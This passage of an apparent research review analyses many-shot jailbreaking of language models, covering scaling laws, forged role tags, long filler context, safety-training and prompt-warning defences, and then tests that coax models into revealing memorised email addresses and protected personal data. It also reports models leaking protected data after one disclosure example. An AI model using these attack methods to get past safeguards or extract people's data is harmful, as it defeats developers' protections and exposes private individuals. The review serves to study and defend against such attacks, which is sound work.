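The same pattern appeared when the demonstrations were harmless. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six ordinary question sets, covering trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the right answer followed a power law on all six. The team concluded that many-shot jailbreaking probably works by the same mechanism as other in-context learning. If so, anything developers do to stop a model from picking up bad behaviour from a prompt might also stop it from picking up a customer's preferred format.

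To show where such a law might come from, they analysed a simplified model in which one component averages internal summaries of the demonstrations and passes on the result. As n grows, this average settles toward a fixed value, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the remaining gap between the expected success rate and its final level also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with α = 1. An ordinary averaging step is therefore enough to produce the shape, but they left open whether real models work this way.

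Other researchers have confirmed the shape on a newer model. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a power law between the number of demonstrations and the negative log-likelihood for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whether a power law is the best description is less clear. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared it with three alternatives, one of which develops the idea behind Wei and colleagues' blend theory. In its simplest form, with a harmful and a safe tendency, the probability of the next harmful answer after n demonstrations is

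[ρ·a^(En+1) + (1 − ρ)·b^(En+1)] / [ρ·a^(En) + (1 − ρ)·b^(En)]

Here ρ is the model's initial leaning toward the harmful tendency, corresponding to λ in Wei and colleagues' theory. The numbers a and b are the probabilities of the harmful answer under the two tendencies. E is an efficiency, fitted to the data, that lets each demonstration count as more or less than one full piece of evidence. Wei and colleagues' theory had no such term, which is partly why it underestimated the number of demonstrations needed.

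On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the four formulas had average relative errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Very different accounts of what the model is doing therefore produce curves that fit about equally well, which weakens the argument that the curve's shape reveals the mechanism. Anil and colleagues also suggest using the law to predict how long a prompt an attack will need, but formulas that agree on the measured range can diverge beyond it. In a trial with small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The error was 0.049 for their formula, 0.062 for the plain power law and 0.114 for the version with the extra constant.

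### Larger models and unfamiliar topics

When Anil and colleagues attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Their exponents were larger, so each additional demonstration had a larger effect. Anthropic singled this out as a particular concern because the most capable models could also do the most damage.

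The finding doesn't hold for every task. For an older family of Anthropic's models, results on questions about common misconceptions and on school mathematics fitted a formula in which model size changed only the floor, not the exponent. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. Larger models seem to pick up some behaviours faster from examples, but a developer can't assume this for a behaviour that nobody has measured.

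An attacker who lacks the dangerous knowledge can't write demonstrations that contain it, so it matters whether examples on other topics also work. When Anil and colleagues tested this with requests for deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as ones about deception itself. For most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, though success still rose with the number of examples. Varied examples may work better because they show a general willingness to comply rather than just a willingness to discriminate.

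In 2025, however, Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 and found that prompts mixing many harmful topics did no better overall than prompts on a single topic. They suggest that their results could differ from Anthropic's because their examples came mostly from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, while Anthropic's were new.

Their other results are harder to explain if a model copies the compliance it sees. They filled a window of 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples of different lengths, and success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. If demonstrations work by showing the model an assistant that breaks its rules, harmless ones should have had no effect.

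These results have another possible explanation, because Kim and colleagues began every prompt in these comparisons with an instruction that was itself a jailbreak. When the instruction was simply to be helpful, the models mostly resisted, though they weakened somewhat near the maximum length. The results may therefore show that a long context makes a different jailbreak more effective, which is a real weakness but not the one Anil and colleagues measured. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before any instruction training, behaved as Anil and colleagues would have predicted: harmful examples made it more vulnerable and harmless ones didn't. Meta had fine-tuned the released version to resist many-shot attacks, and that training may have addressed the copying of harmful examples but not the weakness to long prompts.

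### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed over the two stages of Claude 2.0's ordinary safety training, supervised fine-tuning (on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning. Both stages raised the intercept, which made a harmful answer less likely at any given number of demonstrations. Neither reduced the exponent, so adding demonstrations still made a harmful answer more likely.

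Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more confident in its choices, which alone could raise the negative log-likelihood of every answer it disfavours. To test this, the researchers adjusted the model's confidence after training. The values fell only slightly compared with their rise during training, so greater confidence accounted for only a small part of the rise.

A more direct approach is to include the attack in the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, the team built prompts with up to ten demonstrations, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always used a harmless reply as the correct answer to the final question. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot attacks, again with up to ten demonstrations. They then tested prompts with up to about thirty. In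 both cases the intercept rose, while the exponent for harmful answers and the floor K stayed about the same.

In the invented case, if a developer doubled C from 4 to 8, the harmful answer's probability in a test with 30 demonstrations would fall from 48% to 23%. An attacker with 120 demonstrations would bring it back to 48%. Anthropic likewise described the real result as a delay.

The tests behind this conclusion stopped at about thirty demonstrations, so the prediction that training will fail against hundreds depends on the straight-line trend continuing. Anil and colleagues give no numerical estimates of the exponents before and after training, and a small decrease would be hard to see over so short a range. They also don't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning could work, a question that later research examined with newer models.

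Arora and colleagues offer some independent support for this division between starting point and learning from examples, using another developer's model and a different formula. They fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction training and found that the training had lowered the initial tendency toward harmful behaviour, but that enough demonstrations still brought the behaviour back. In their small artificial models, a little extra training changed only the starting point, but a lot of it began to change what the models had learned about the unwanted task, and larger models needed more. Safety training may therefore fail to change the exponent only because developers do relatively little of it.

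A higher intercept could be enough to protect a product with a short context window, since the attacker runs out of room for examples. That protection is fragile because other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with a known jailbreak that works through wording alone, harmful answers became more likely at every length they tried.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

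Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better than training, at least in one case. The team tested two defences on Claude 2.0 against attacks with 205 demonstrations. The In-Context Defense, which placed 20 refusals before the attack, reduced the success rate from 61% to 54%. A cautionary warning reduced it to 2%. This second defence added a warning before the attack that the coming question might be a trick, and a shorter reminder after the final question to answer only if doing so didn't conflict with the model's principles.

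The blend theory would predict the poor result for refusals, since there were only 20 of them against 205 examples of compliance. A developer could add more refusals but would then have to match the length of every attack, whereas the warning doesn't depend on quantity. Part of the warning also comes last, which probably helps because models tend to follow the later of two conflicting lines, but Anil and colleagues didn't test its two halves separately.

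The main text describes the questions behind these figures as covering deception alone, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix fits better, because the undefended success rates at 205 demonstrations average 59% across the categories, close to the 61% baseline, whereas the rate for deception alone was 73%. On 256 questions, a rate of 2% is about five harmful answers.

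The experiment also used fixed attacks that nobody had rewritten to get around the warning. An attacker who knew about the warning could try to evade it, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it was watching for variations that might escape detection. The warning's effect on ordinary users is also unknown, and Anil and colleagues left testing it to future work. A developer would have to attach the warning to every prompt or find a reliable way to identify suspicious ones, and a model repeatedly warned that a question may be a trick could start refusing legitimate questions from people such as novelists and locksmiths.

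## Whether training and input cleaning remove the effect

In 2024, Anil and colleagues concluded that training on many-shot attacks only delays them, because it raised the intercept of the power law without changing the exponent. A year later, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery got the opposite result with a small open model. After they fine-tuned it, adding demonstrations mostly stopped helping the attacker. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study, and the new experiment reused its set of insults.

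### Fine-tuning against longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. In the attack examples, an assistant answers harmful questions or insults the user 8 to 65 times, then replies properly to a new question. The training rewarded only that last reply. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational skills and its ability to learn from a prompt.

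The second defence was to remove role tags from the input. These tags are markers that label each turn as the user's or the assistant's. An attacker who can type them into a message can forge assistant turns that look genuine to the model. If the company running the model strips them out, the attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the training attacks used real tags and half used invented ones.

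Input cleaning only works where the company controls the format. Companies don't control it with open models or with services that let programmers write the earlier assistant turns.

The tests used 100 attacks from each of four sets, with up to 48 demonstrations (28 for one set). Two sets came from the same sources as the training attacks but used different examples, and the other two were new to the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge rated appropriate under the longest attack, with Claude's figure first.

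| Test set | Original model | Original, tags removed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, source used in training | 56 / 54 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 97 |
| Insults, source used in training | 4 / 3 | 27 / 46 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 98 |
| Harmful questions, first new source | 71 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful questions, second new source | 79 / 78 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 99 |

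The judges approved between 92% and 99% of the original model's answers when the prompt contained no demonstrations. The fine-tuned model under attack therefore did about as well as the original model without an attack. Input cleaning alone was enough for harmful questions but not for insults.

The slopes are less uniform. Each is the change in the logarithm of the average negative log-likelihood per token when the number of demonstrations doubles, so a negative slope means more examples make the bad answer more likely. On insults, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to +0.001. On the two new sets of harmful questions, the fine-tuned model had slopes of +0.010 and +0.002. But on harmful questions from the source used in training, where one would expect the best result, the slope was still −0.011.

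A flatter slope also doesn't prove that the exponent fell. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines on logarithmic scales, and a higher floor K flattens such a line too. With C = 4, α = 0.5 and no floor, the power law falls from 4 at 1 demonstration to 1 at 16, a factor of four. With a floor of 2, it falls from 6 to 3, a factor of only two, and a straight line through those points would suggest an exponent of 0.25 even though α is still 0.5. Either change is good for a defender, but the two studies may not have measured the same quantity.

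### Side effects of the training

A model trained to ignore bad examples might start to ignore good ones too. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task in which the model sees rows of ones and zeros, each followed by the matching row of "odds" and "evens", and must infer the rule without instructions. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original, but the task resembles the number puzzles in the training data. A stricter test would measure an ability the training did not protect, such as copying a customer's preferred tone from earlier replies.

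The fine-tuned model also refused significantly fewer of 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous than the original model did, and it was at least as good at refusing 200 toxic requests. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73. However, when the judges compared the two models' answers from ordinary conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's more than twice as often. This may be because the fine-tuned model wrote fewer lists and explanations.

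Other kinds of safety fine-tuning have worked less well on the same Llama model. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that train on conversations containing multi-turn attacks. These cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28% and 25%. One, MUSE, also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 9% to 28%. Neither method was built specifically for many-shot attacks, so the content of the training data probably matters a good deal.

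Ackerman and Panickssery tried two other approaches and abandoned both. They added vectors to the model's internal activations to help it distinguish the user's text from its own, but this either did nothing or disrupted ordinary in-context learning too. They also trained the model on the forged bad answers as well as the good final one. This flattened the slopes very effectively, but they thought it too dangerous to pursue because the model might learn the bad behaviour.

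### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery write that their fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set unless the training data includes examples with invented role tags. They give no figures for that comparison, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

A simpler possible explanation is the length of the training attacks. The 2024 team trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested with about thirty, roughly three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations, or 65 insulting ones, and never tested with more than 48. Their results on the new sets show that the protection carries over to unfamiliar questions, but they didn't test whether it carries over to attacks longer than those used in training, which is where the 2024 training failed.

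The models also differed. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 and a smaller relative of it, while Ackerman and Panickssery used Llama 3.1, which had already had some training against this attack. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour that follow demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, and reports that this neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery's "untuned" model had therefore already received a treatment much like theirs, yet it still gave inappropriate answers to nearly half of one set after 48 demonstrations. Meta published its comparison for the largest version, with 405 billion weights, and the 8-billion-weight version may have benefited less. The smaller version may also have been unusually easy to improve with a second round of such training.

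Researchers could separate most of these explanations by fine-tuning four copies of one model, one for each combination of attack length (up to ten or up to fifty demonstrations) and tags (with or without invented ones). They would then attack all four with several hundred demonstrations on unfamiliar questions, and fit the exponent and the floor separately. If both copies trained on up to fifty demonstrations resist the attacks and both trained on up to ten do not, the length of the training attacks made the difference. If resistance depends instead on training with invented tags, Ackerman and Panickssery are right. They suspect that cleaning worked partly because an 8-billion-weight model can't make sense of unfamiliar tags, so the experiment would need repeating on a larger model.

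### The projection to 256 demonstrations

Ackerman and Panickssery also estimated when their fine-tuned model would fail. On the harmful questions where its slope was still negative, they judged that jailbreaks begin once the average negative log-likelihood falls to about 1.0 per token. They extended the line and estimated that reaching this point would take about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is about four times the 8,192-token context window they reported for the model.

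Llama 3.1 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, not 8,192, according to Kim and colleagues, who filled it in their own experiments. Meta's account of attacks with 256 demonstrations is also hard to reconcile with the smaller figure.

An attacker can fit about 1,000 demonstrations of 125 tokens each in a prompt, well over the number needed to reach the projected failure. The tests stopped at about a twentieth of that capacity. On this set of questions, the 2025 result may be another case in which the effect was delayed rather than removed. The slopes for the other three sets were flat or positive, so they show no sign of this.

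The projection is uncertain, though, and may be too pessimistic. With cleaned inputs, the original model had already fallen slightly below 1.0 after 48 demonstrations and still answered appropriately 99% of the time. If failure starts only at that lower level, the same slope would not reach it until roughly 14,000 demonstrations, which would need well over a million tokens. The line is nearly flat, so a small change in the assumed threshold moves the projected failure point a long way. Anyone with enough computing power could settle the question by running the model with 256 demonstrations and then with 1,000.

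### Imitation or sheer length

Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model not to copy a misbehaving assistant. Kim and colleagues argue that copying is not the main problem, in which case this training would help much less. They chose 50 clearly harmful requests that their models refused when asked directly, and put up to 128,000 tokens of other text in front of them. This text was harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a collection of essays, or the meaningless mock Latin that designers use as filler. They ran each test five times, with the examples in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

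The table below gives attack success rates for prompts that all began with a jailbreak instruction. In every row except the top one, the added text filled nearly the whole context window.

| Text before the request | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful questions and answers | 85% | 0% | 87% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 2% | 71% |
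| Mock Latin as questions and answers | 76% | 4% | 10% |
| Essays | 15% | 0% | 68% |
| Mock Latin as continuous text | 95% | 5% | 18% |

The best evidence that length matters comes from keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. With 128 harmful demonstrations of about 1,000 tokens each, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 88% on Llama-3.1-70B. With 128 demonstrations of about 250 tokens each, it succeeded 4% of the time on both. Longer answers also contain more compliance to imitate, so this comparison doesn't rule out imitation. But mock Latin contains no compliance, and it raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 95%.

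The effect could also appear very suddenly. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful and no jailbreak, 256 harmful demonstrations succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 10% of the time and 512 succeeded 92% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the rates were 4% and 78%. A jump like this near the end of the window looks more like a model losing its grip on a long prompt than like evidence adding up one example at a time. (A success rate can also hide a gradual change until it crosses some threshold, so the shape alone is not decisive.)

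Other researchers have found that length matters even without harmful examples. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long, harmless context made attacks more successful on models from several developers, and that success also depended on where the request appeared in that context. However, *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which tested models acting as agents, found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the context grew, and rose for some models.

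Some of Kim and colleagues' own results also count against the idea that length is the main cause. A single harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens long, raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%, while 256 of them, totalling more than 60,000 tokens, lowered it to zero. The single example's effect therefore did not come from its length. On Qwen2.5-7B, mock Latin in the form of questions and answers left the rate at 10%, the same as with no added text, while harmful examples of the same total length raised it to 87%, so content made nearly all the difference on that model.

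Ackerman and Panickssery's tag experiment gives the best argument for imitation. On one set of questions, 48 harmful demonstrations with real role tags made the original Llama-3.1-8B misbehave about 45% of the time, compared with 1% for the same kind of demonstrations with invented tags. The prompts were about equal in length and amount of harmful text, but only the real tags made the bad answers look like the assistant's own earlier turns. That difference should matter a great deal if the model is continuing its own pattern of behaviour, and very little if it is just overwhelmed by text.

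This may also explain why Kim and colleagues found so little imitation in that model. In their tests with an ordinary instruction, harmful demonstrations never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, at any length. They marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant", which makes their prompts resemble the cleaned inputs, so they may have tested imitation in the format where it works worst.

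Bad examples can also do damage in short prompts that use little of a modern context window. Emergent misalignment means that a model shown bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) found misaligned answers in 1% to 24% of cases with 16 examples in the prompt, depending on the model and the subject, and some appeared after only two examples. Telling the model to put safety first reduced the problem, and telling it to put the context first made it worse.

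A compromise would be that models imitate answering in general, so any answered question, harmful or not, makes them more likely to answer the next one. Kim and colleagues suggest something like this, and it would explain why the single harmless example had such a large effect. But if this were the full explanation, replacing harmful examples with harmless ones would not change the result. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed the two kinds and found that they were not simply interchangeable. Adding harmless examples sometimes made the four models more willing to comply with harmful requests and sometimes less.

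The results suggest two weaknesses. Models copy an assistant that appears to be themselves, and a long prompt can separately weaken their resistance to some other jailbreak, such as a hostile instruction. The missing experiment would keep the total length fixed and vary the content, role tags and opening instruction independently. Kim and colleagues also did not report results for long harmless text with an ordinary instruction, which would show the effect of length alone.

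### Imitation as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues offer a more specific account of imitation. They measured a model's internal activations at the end of a fixed harmful question while adding harmful demonstrations before it. With one demonstration, the activations lay among those that harmful questions normally produce. With 2, 4 and 8 they moved steadily away, and with 16 they lay among those for harmless questions. Chen and colleagues interpret this as fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt, with each demonstration acting like one training step. In simplified notation, the shift in the activations is

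Δz ≈ −(η/N)·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where η is a step size, N is the number of demonstrations and gᵢ is the way the activations would shift if the weights changed so as to raise the model's error on demonstration i. The minus sign reverses that shift, because a training step lowers the error.

The formula doesn't explain why more demonstrations have more effect. It divides by N, so the result is an average, and averaging a hundred similar steps gives nothing larger than one of them. The drift would grow only if η grew with N, and the theory gives no reason why it should. In the measurements, every added demonstration also made the prompt longer, and there was no comparison with harmless text of equal length to show whether the drift came from the content.

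The defence they drew from this theory is more convincing than the theory itself. It adds one example of a refusal to the prompt, and how well it works depends mostly on where the example goes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the example, 58% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attack and 4.2% with it after the final question. This helps explain why Anil and colleagues got so little from 20 refusals placed before an attack and so much from a warning that partly came after it. The added refusal hardly changed scores on ordinary tasks or the refusal rate for harmless prompts. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and one who did might be able to write a prompt that evades it.

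### Frontier models and their classifiers

Most public many-shot figures are for older models. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 demonstrations, and about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32. Their numbers need some caution because they report 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 demonstrations in one place and with 256 in another.

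OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests of a much newer model. One uses a fixed collection of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and half of these came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. In the other, an attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors in both. But the jailbreak section gives no result for many-shot prompts and no breakdown by number of demonstrations, so readers can't tell whether further examples have stopped helping an attacker or still help, but from a lower initial success rate. Developers can publish such results, as Meta did in a 2024 paper that reported a many-shot test and how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests.

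Demonstrations are still worth testing on recent models. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) reported in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that few-shot prompts could override safety training in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Both work for Adversa AI, which sells AI security services.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the safeguards that its products add to the model, so the scores apply to the model alone, not to the product customers use. Many of these safeguards are classifiers, which Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 describes as separate AI systems that detect likely misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and prevent the main model from responding.

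A classifier that reads the input should easily detect an ordinary many-shot attack, because the prompt contains hundreds of harmful answers. If long harmless text also weakens a model, an attack that uses it is much harder to detect, because only the final request looks suspicious. Long inputs can also make the classifiers fail. *LongGuard* (2026) examines this failure by placing harmful passages from 17 public benchmarks inside long harmless text. Most of its samples are artificial, so real conversations may be easier or harder to screen. A classifier that reads only the model's answer avoids this problem, because answers to many-shot prompts are usually no longer than other answers.

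## Drawing out personal data with examples: the DecodingTrust email and conversation tests

Testers can also use examples to look for personal data. *DecodingTrust* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports two such tests on OpenAI's March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first looked for email addresses the models might have memorised in training. The second put personal data into a conversation, told the model to protect it and then asked for it. Both models are now more than three years old, but researchers still use the tests, and the results of the first are easy to misread.

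### Asking for Enron addresses

The addresses came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of more than 600,000 emails by employees of the collapsed energy company. OpenAI had not published a list of its training data, but Wang and colleagues assumed that the data included these emails because they are part of the Pile, a public text dataset that other developers had used to train models.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, had already extracted a list of names and email addresses from the corpus to test GPT-Neo, a family of small open models trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues reused their prompts and their list of about 3,300 pairs. The list leaves out addresses at Enron itself, because a model could work those out from their obvious pattern of first name, dot, last name.

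Each prompt gave the email addresses of zero, one or five other people, in sentences of the form "the email address of [name] is [address]", and then started the same sentence for the target. Only the first address in the output counted. In one version of the test, the example addresses had the same domain (the part after the @ sign) as the target's. When there were no examples, an extra sentence gave the domain. In the other version, the examples came from different domains, so the model had to supply the target's domain itself.

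The table shows the results for GPT-4 and, from Huang and colleagues' earlier study, the results for the largest GPT-Neo model and a simple rule for guessing addresses.

| Examples | GPT-4, domain unknown | GPT-4, domain known | GPT-Neo, domain known | Guessing rule, domain known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 48.2% | 37.1% | 46.9% |

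Wang and colleagues also tried three other wordings. Neither model scored above 0.52% with any wording when the domain was unknown. GPT-4 scored between 42% and 48% with all four wordings when the domain was known and the prompt included five examples.

GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to the wording. When given the full sentence and a known domain but no examples, it got only 0.2% right, and it often replied that the address was unknown or unavailable. Five examples raised that to 27.7%. Some of this rise probably came from getting the model to answer at all, as in a jailbreak, so the increase doesn't measure only what the model had memorized.

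Wang and colleagues interpreted the results as leakage of training data. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-Neo, concluded that larger models tend to reveal more, and suggested that memory improves with size. They also suggested that a known email domain helps a model recall the right address.

### How a model can guess an address

A model can produce a correct email address that it has never seen. Suppose a prompt gives Orla Venn's address as ovenn@foxbury.example and Casper Dune's as cdune@foxbury.example, then asks for Mira Tolland's. Anyone who reads the two examples would guess mtolland@foxbury.example. If all Foxbury staff addresses follow this pattern, the guess is correct, and the test counts it as a leak.

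To tell guessing from recall, a tester needs people whose addresses were not in the training data and people whose addresses don't follow the convention. The table compares a model that can only guess with one that can only recall.

| Person | Address at foxbury.example | In the training data? | Guessing only | Recall only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Tolland | mtolland | Yes | Right | Right |
| Jonas Reed | jreed | No | Right | Wrong |
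| Pia Strand | skylark77 | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Leah Moss | teapot4 | No | Wrong | Wrong |

Pia's address can help distinguish the two models because nobody could derive "skylark77" from her name, but Mira's can't. Jonas's address also helps, because if a model does as well on people like Jonas as on people like Mira, having seen the addresses in training made no difference. A control can therefore run the same prompts on two groups with similar names, domains and conventions, only one of which was in the training data, and subtract one success rate from the other.

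Outsiders don't know what was in the training data of a closed model such as GPT-4, but they could still test for memorization by asking for the email addresses of invented employees at a real company. If the model gives addresses in the company's usual format as readily for invented people as for real ones, its correct answers about real people are weak evidence that it memorized their addresses.

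### The guessing rule

Huang and colleagues' rule shows how well guessing alone can recover email addresses. It recognises 28 patterns for building the first part of an address from a name, such as first initial plus surname. Among the patterns that suit the target's name, it applies the one most common in the examples, then adds the domain. With no examples, it uses a fixed default for each length of name. The rule stores no addresses, although Huang and colleagues studied the dataset before choosing the patterns.

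With five examples, GPT-4 beat this rule by 1.3 percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance with about 3,300 addresses. With one example, it did 11 points worse. Its only clear lead was 3 points, with no examples. That lead could reflect some recall, but GPT-4 could also have adapted its guess to the name or the company, while the rule always used the same default. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-Neo but not with the rule, so GPT-4's score looked like evidence of memory even though a short program could match it.

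The rise with more examples also fits guessing better. Five colleagues' addresses contain no information about Mira's except the domain and the convention. GPT-4 gave the right domain only 54% of the time with one example, but 99% of the time with five. Over the same range, its accuracy rose about 9 points on the part before the @ sign, from 39.5% to 48.3%, and 16 points on whole addresses. Nearly half of the improvement on whole addresses therefore came from copying the domain more reliably.

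GPT-4 got the part before the @ sign right 48% of the time when the five examples shared the target's domain, but only 21% of the time when they came from other domains. Wang and colleagues suggest that the domain helps the model find a memory. A simpler explanation is that the model may be guessing. Colleagues' addresses often follow the same convention, so examples from the same company are a better guide than examples from elsewhere.

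Equal totals don't prove that GPT-4 and the rule succeeded on the same people. GPT-4 could have recalled some irregular addresses and missed some regular ones. Huang and colleagues checked this for GPT-Neo by counting the correct answers that fitted none of their patterns. With five examples and a known domain, the largest model got 1,200 addresses right, only 17 of them irregular. Wang and colleagues' tables don't include this count for GPT-4, though it would be the easiest way to look for recall in their results.

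### Signs of real recall

Some of GPT-Neo's correct answers did come from memory. Huang and colleagues gave the largest model the 200 tokens preceding each address in the original email, and it completed 285 addresses correctly, or 8.8%. Of these, 42 were irregular, a share about ten times as high as in the test with five examples. The correctly completed addresses also tended to appear more often in the corpus, with a median of 30 appearances compared with 6 for the whole list. In the test with five examples, the median for correct answers was 7, so repetition, which makes text easier to memorise, barely mattered there.

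Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the control with unseen addresses, using an equal number of Enron addresses that were absent from the training data. The prompt imitated the header of a quoted email and gave no examples and no domain. GPT-Neo got 1.24% of the seen addresses right and 0.19% of the unseen ones, or about 40 compared with 6 on a list of 3,238 people. Most of the few successes with this prompt therefore depended on the training data. They reported this comparison only for prompts without a domain, where scores were low, and not for the prompts that produced the high scores.

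Wang and colleagues repeated the test with original email text on OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 completed at most 5.2% of the addresses and GPT-4 at most 4.0%, fewer than the much smaller GPT-Neo. Wang and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions made the models more likely to reply that they lacked enough information. Because a model may have declined to continue the text, a low score does not show that it hasn't memorized the addresses.

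A larger study tested the guessing explanation directly. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, used three open models whose training data is public, so they could check whether it contained a given address. They covered 32 languages and scored how much of each answer the prompt already gave away:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here s is the personal detail, p is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest run of characters that appears in both, and |s| is the length of s. The score for an email address is the average of the scores for the parts before and after the @ sign, weighted by length and ignoring endings such as ".com". If the prompt contains Mira Tolland's name and the domain, it matches 7 of the 8 letters in "mtolland" and all 7 in "foxbury", so the score is 14/15, or 0.93. Pia Strand's address would score only about 0.5,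 almost all of it from the domain.

When the prompt contained a name, sometimes with a phone number, but no examples, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them similar to the person's name. In the tests with a name alone, the model gave no correct addresses in any language when the overlap was below the average of 0.36. Results were similar when the prompt contained the original text before an address. Correct answers had an average overlap of 0.90, and the success rate was close to zero when the overlap was under 0.5.

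Looking only at addresses with low overlap can miss memorisation, because a model may have memorised an address that is also easy to guess. Luo and colleagues therefore tested 16,826 records whose email addresses did not appear in the training data. At every level of overlap, the models did almost equally well on seen and unseen addresses. This is the same comparison as the one between Mira and Jonas, and it showed almost no sign of recall in these models.

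They also tested GPT-J-6B, another open model trained on the Pile, on the Enron addresses. Given only a person's name, it produced 28 correct addresses, or 0.21%, half of them at general providers such as Hotmail.

The two studies' results differ on unseen addresses, since GPT-Neo did better on ones it had seen. Repetition may explain the difference, because the addresses that GPT-Neo recalled from an email header appeared a median of about 20 times in the corpus, while an ordinary person's details on the web may appear only once or twice. Given the rule's score, most of the 48.2% was probably guessing. The exact share that was recall is unknown because neither study ran the control on GPT-4 with five examples and a known domain.

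Phone numbers would make a better test because no convention connects them to names. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a list of 3,113 names and phone numbers from the Enron emails that could be used. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT, given no examples, recovered many email addresses at Enron's own predictable domain, but none of 100 at other domains and no complete phone numbers. Given names and email addresses, Luo and colleagues' models produced a few correct phone numbers, all in Russian, but in every case the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

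### Personal data in a conversation

Guessing matters much less in Wang and colleagues' second test, where the tester puts the secret in the prompt. The tester uses a system prompt to tell the model to protect private details that an earlier user has typed in, then asks for one person's information.

The test covered 18 kinds of data, including phone numbers, passwords, credit card numbers and US Social Security numbers, with 100 runs for each kind in each setting. Names and email addresses came from the Enron list, and the researchers generated the other details at random. Two of the kinds were made up, a "canary number" made of digits and a "canary code" made of letters.

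| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaked several kinds, including phone numbers and passwords | Protected every kind |
| Examples of refusing | Still leaked some kinds, including email addresses and secret keys | Protected every kind |
| One example of disclosing | Leaked every kind | Leaked some kinds, including email addresses and phone numbers |
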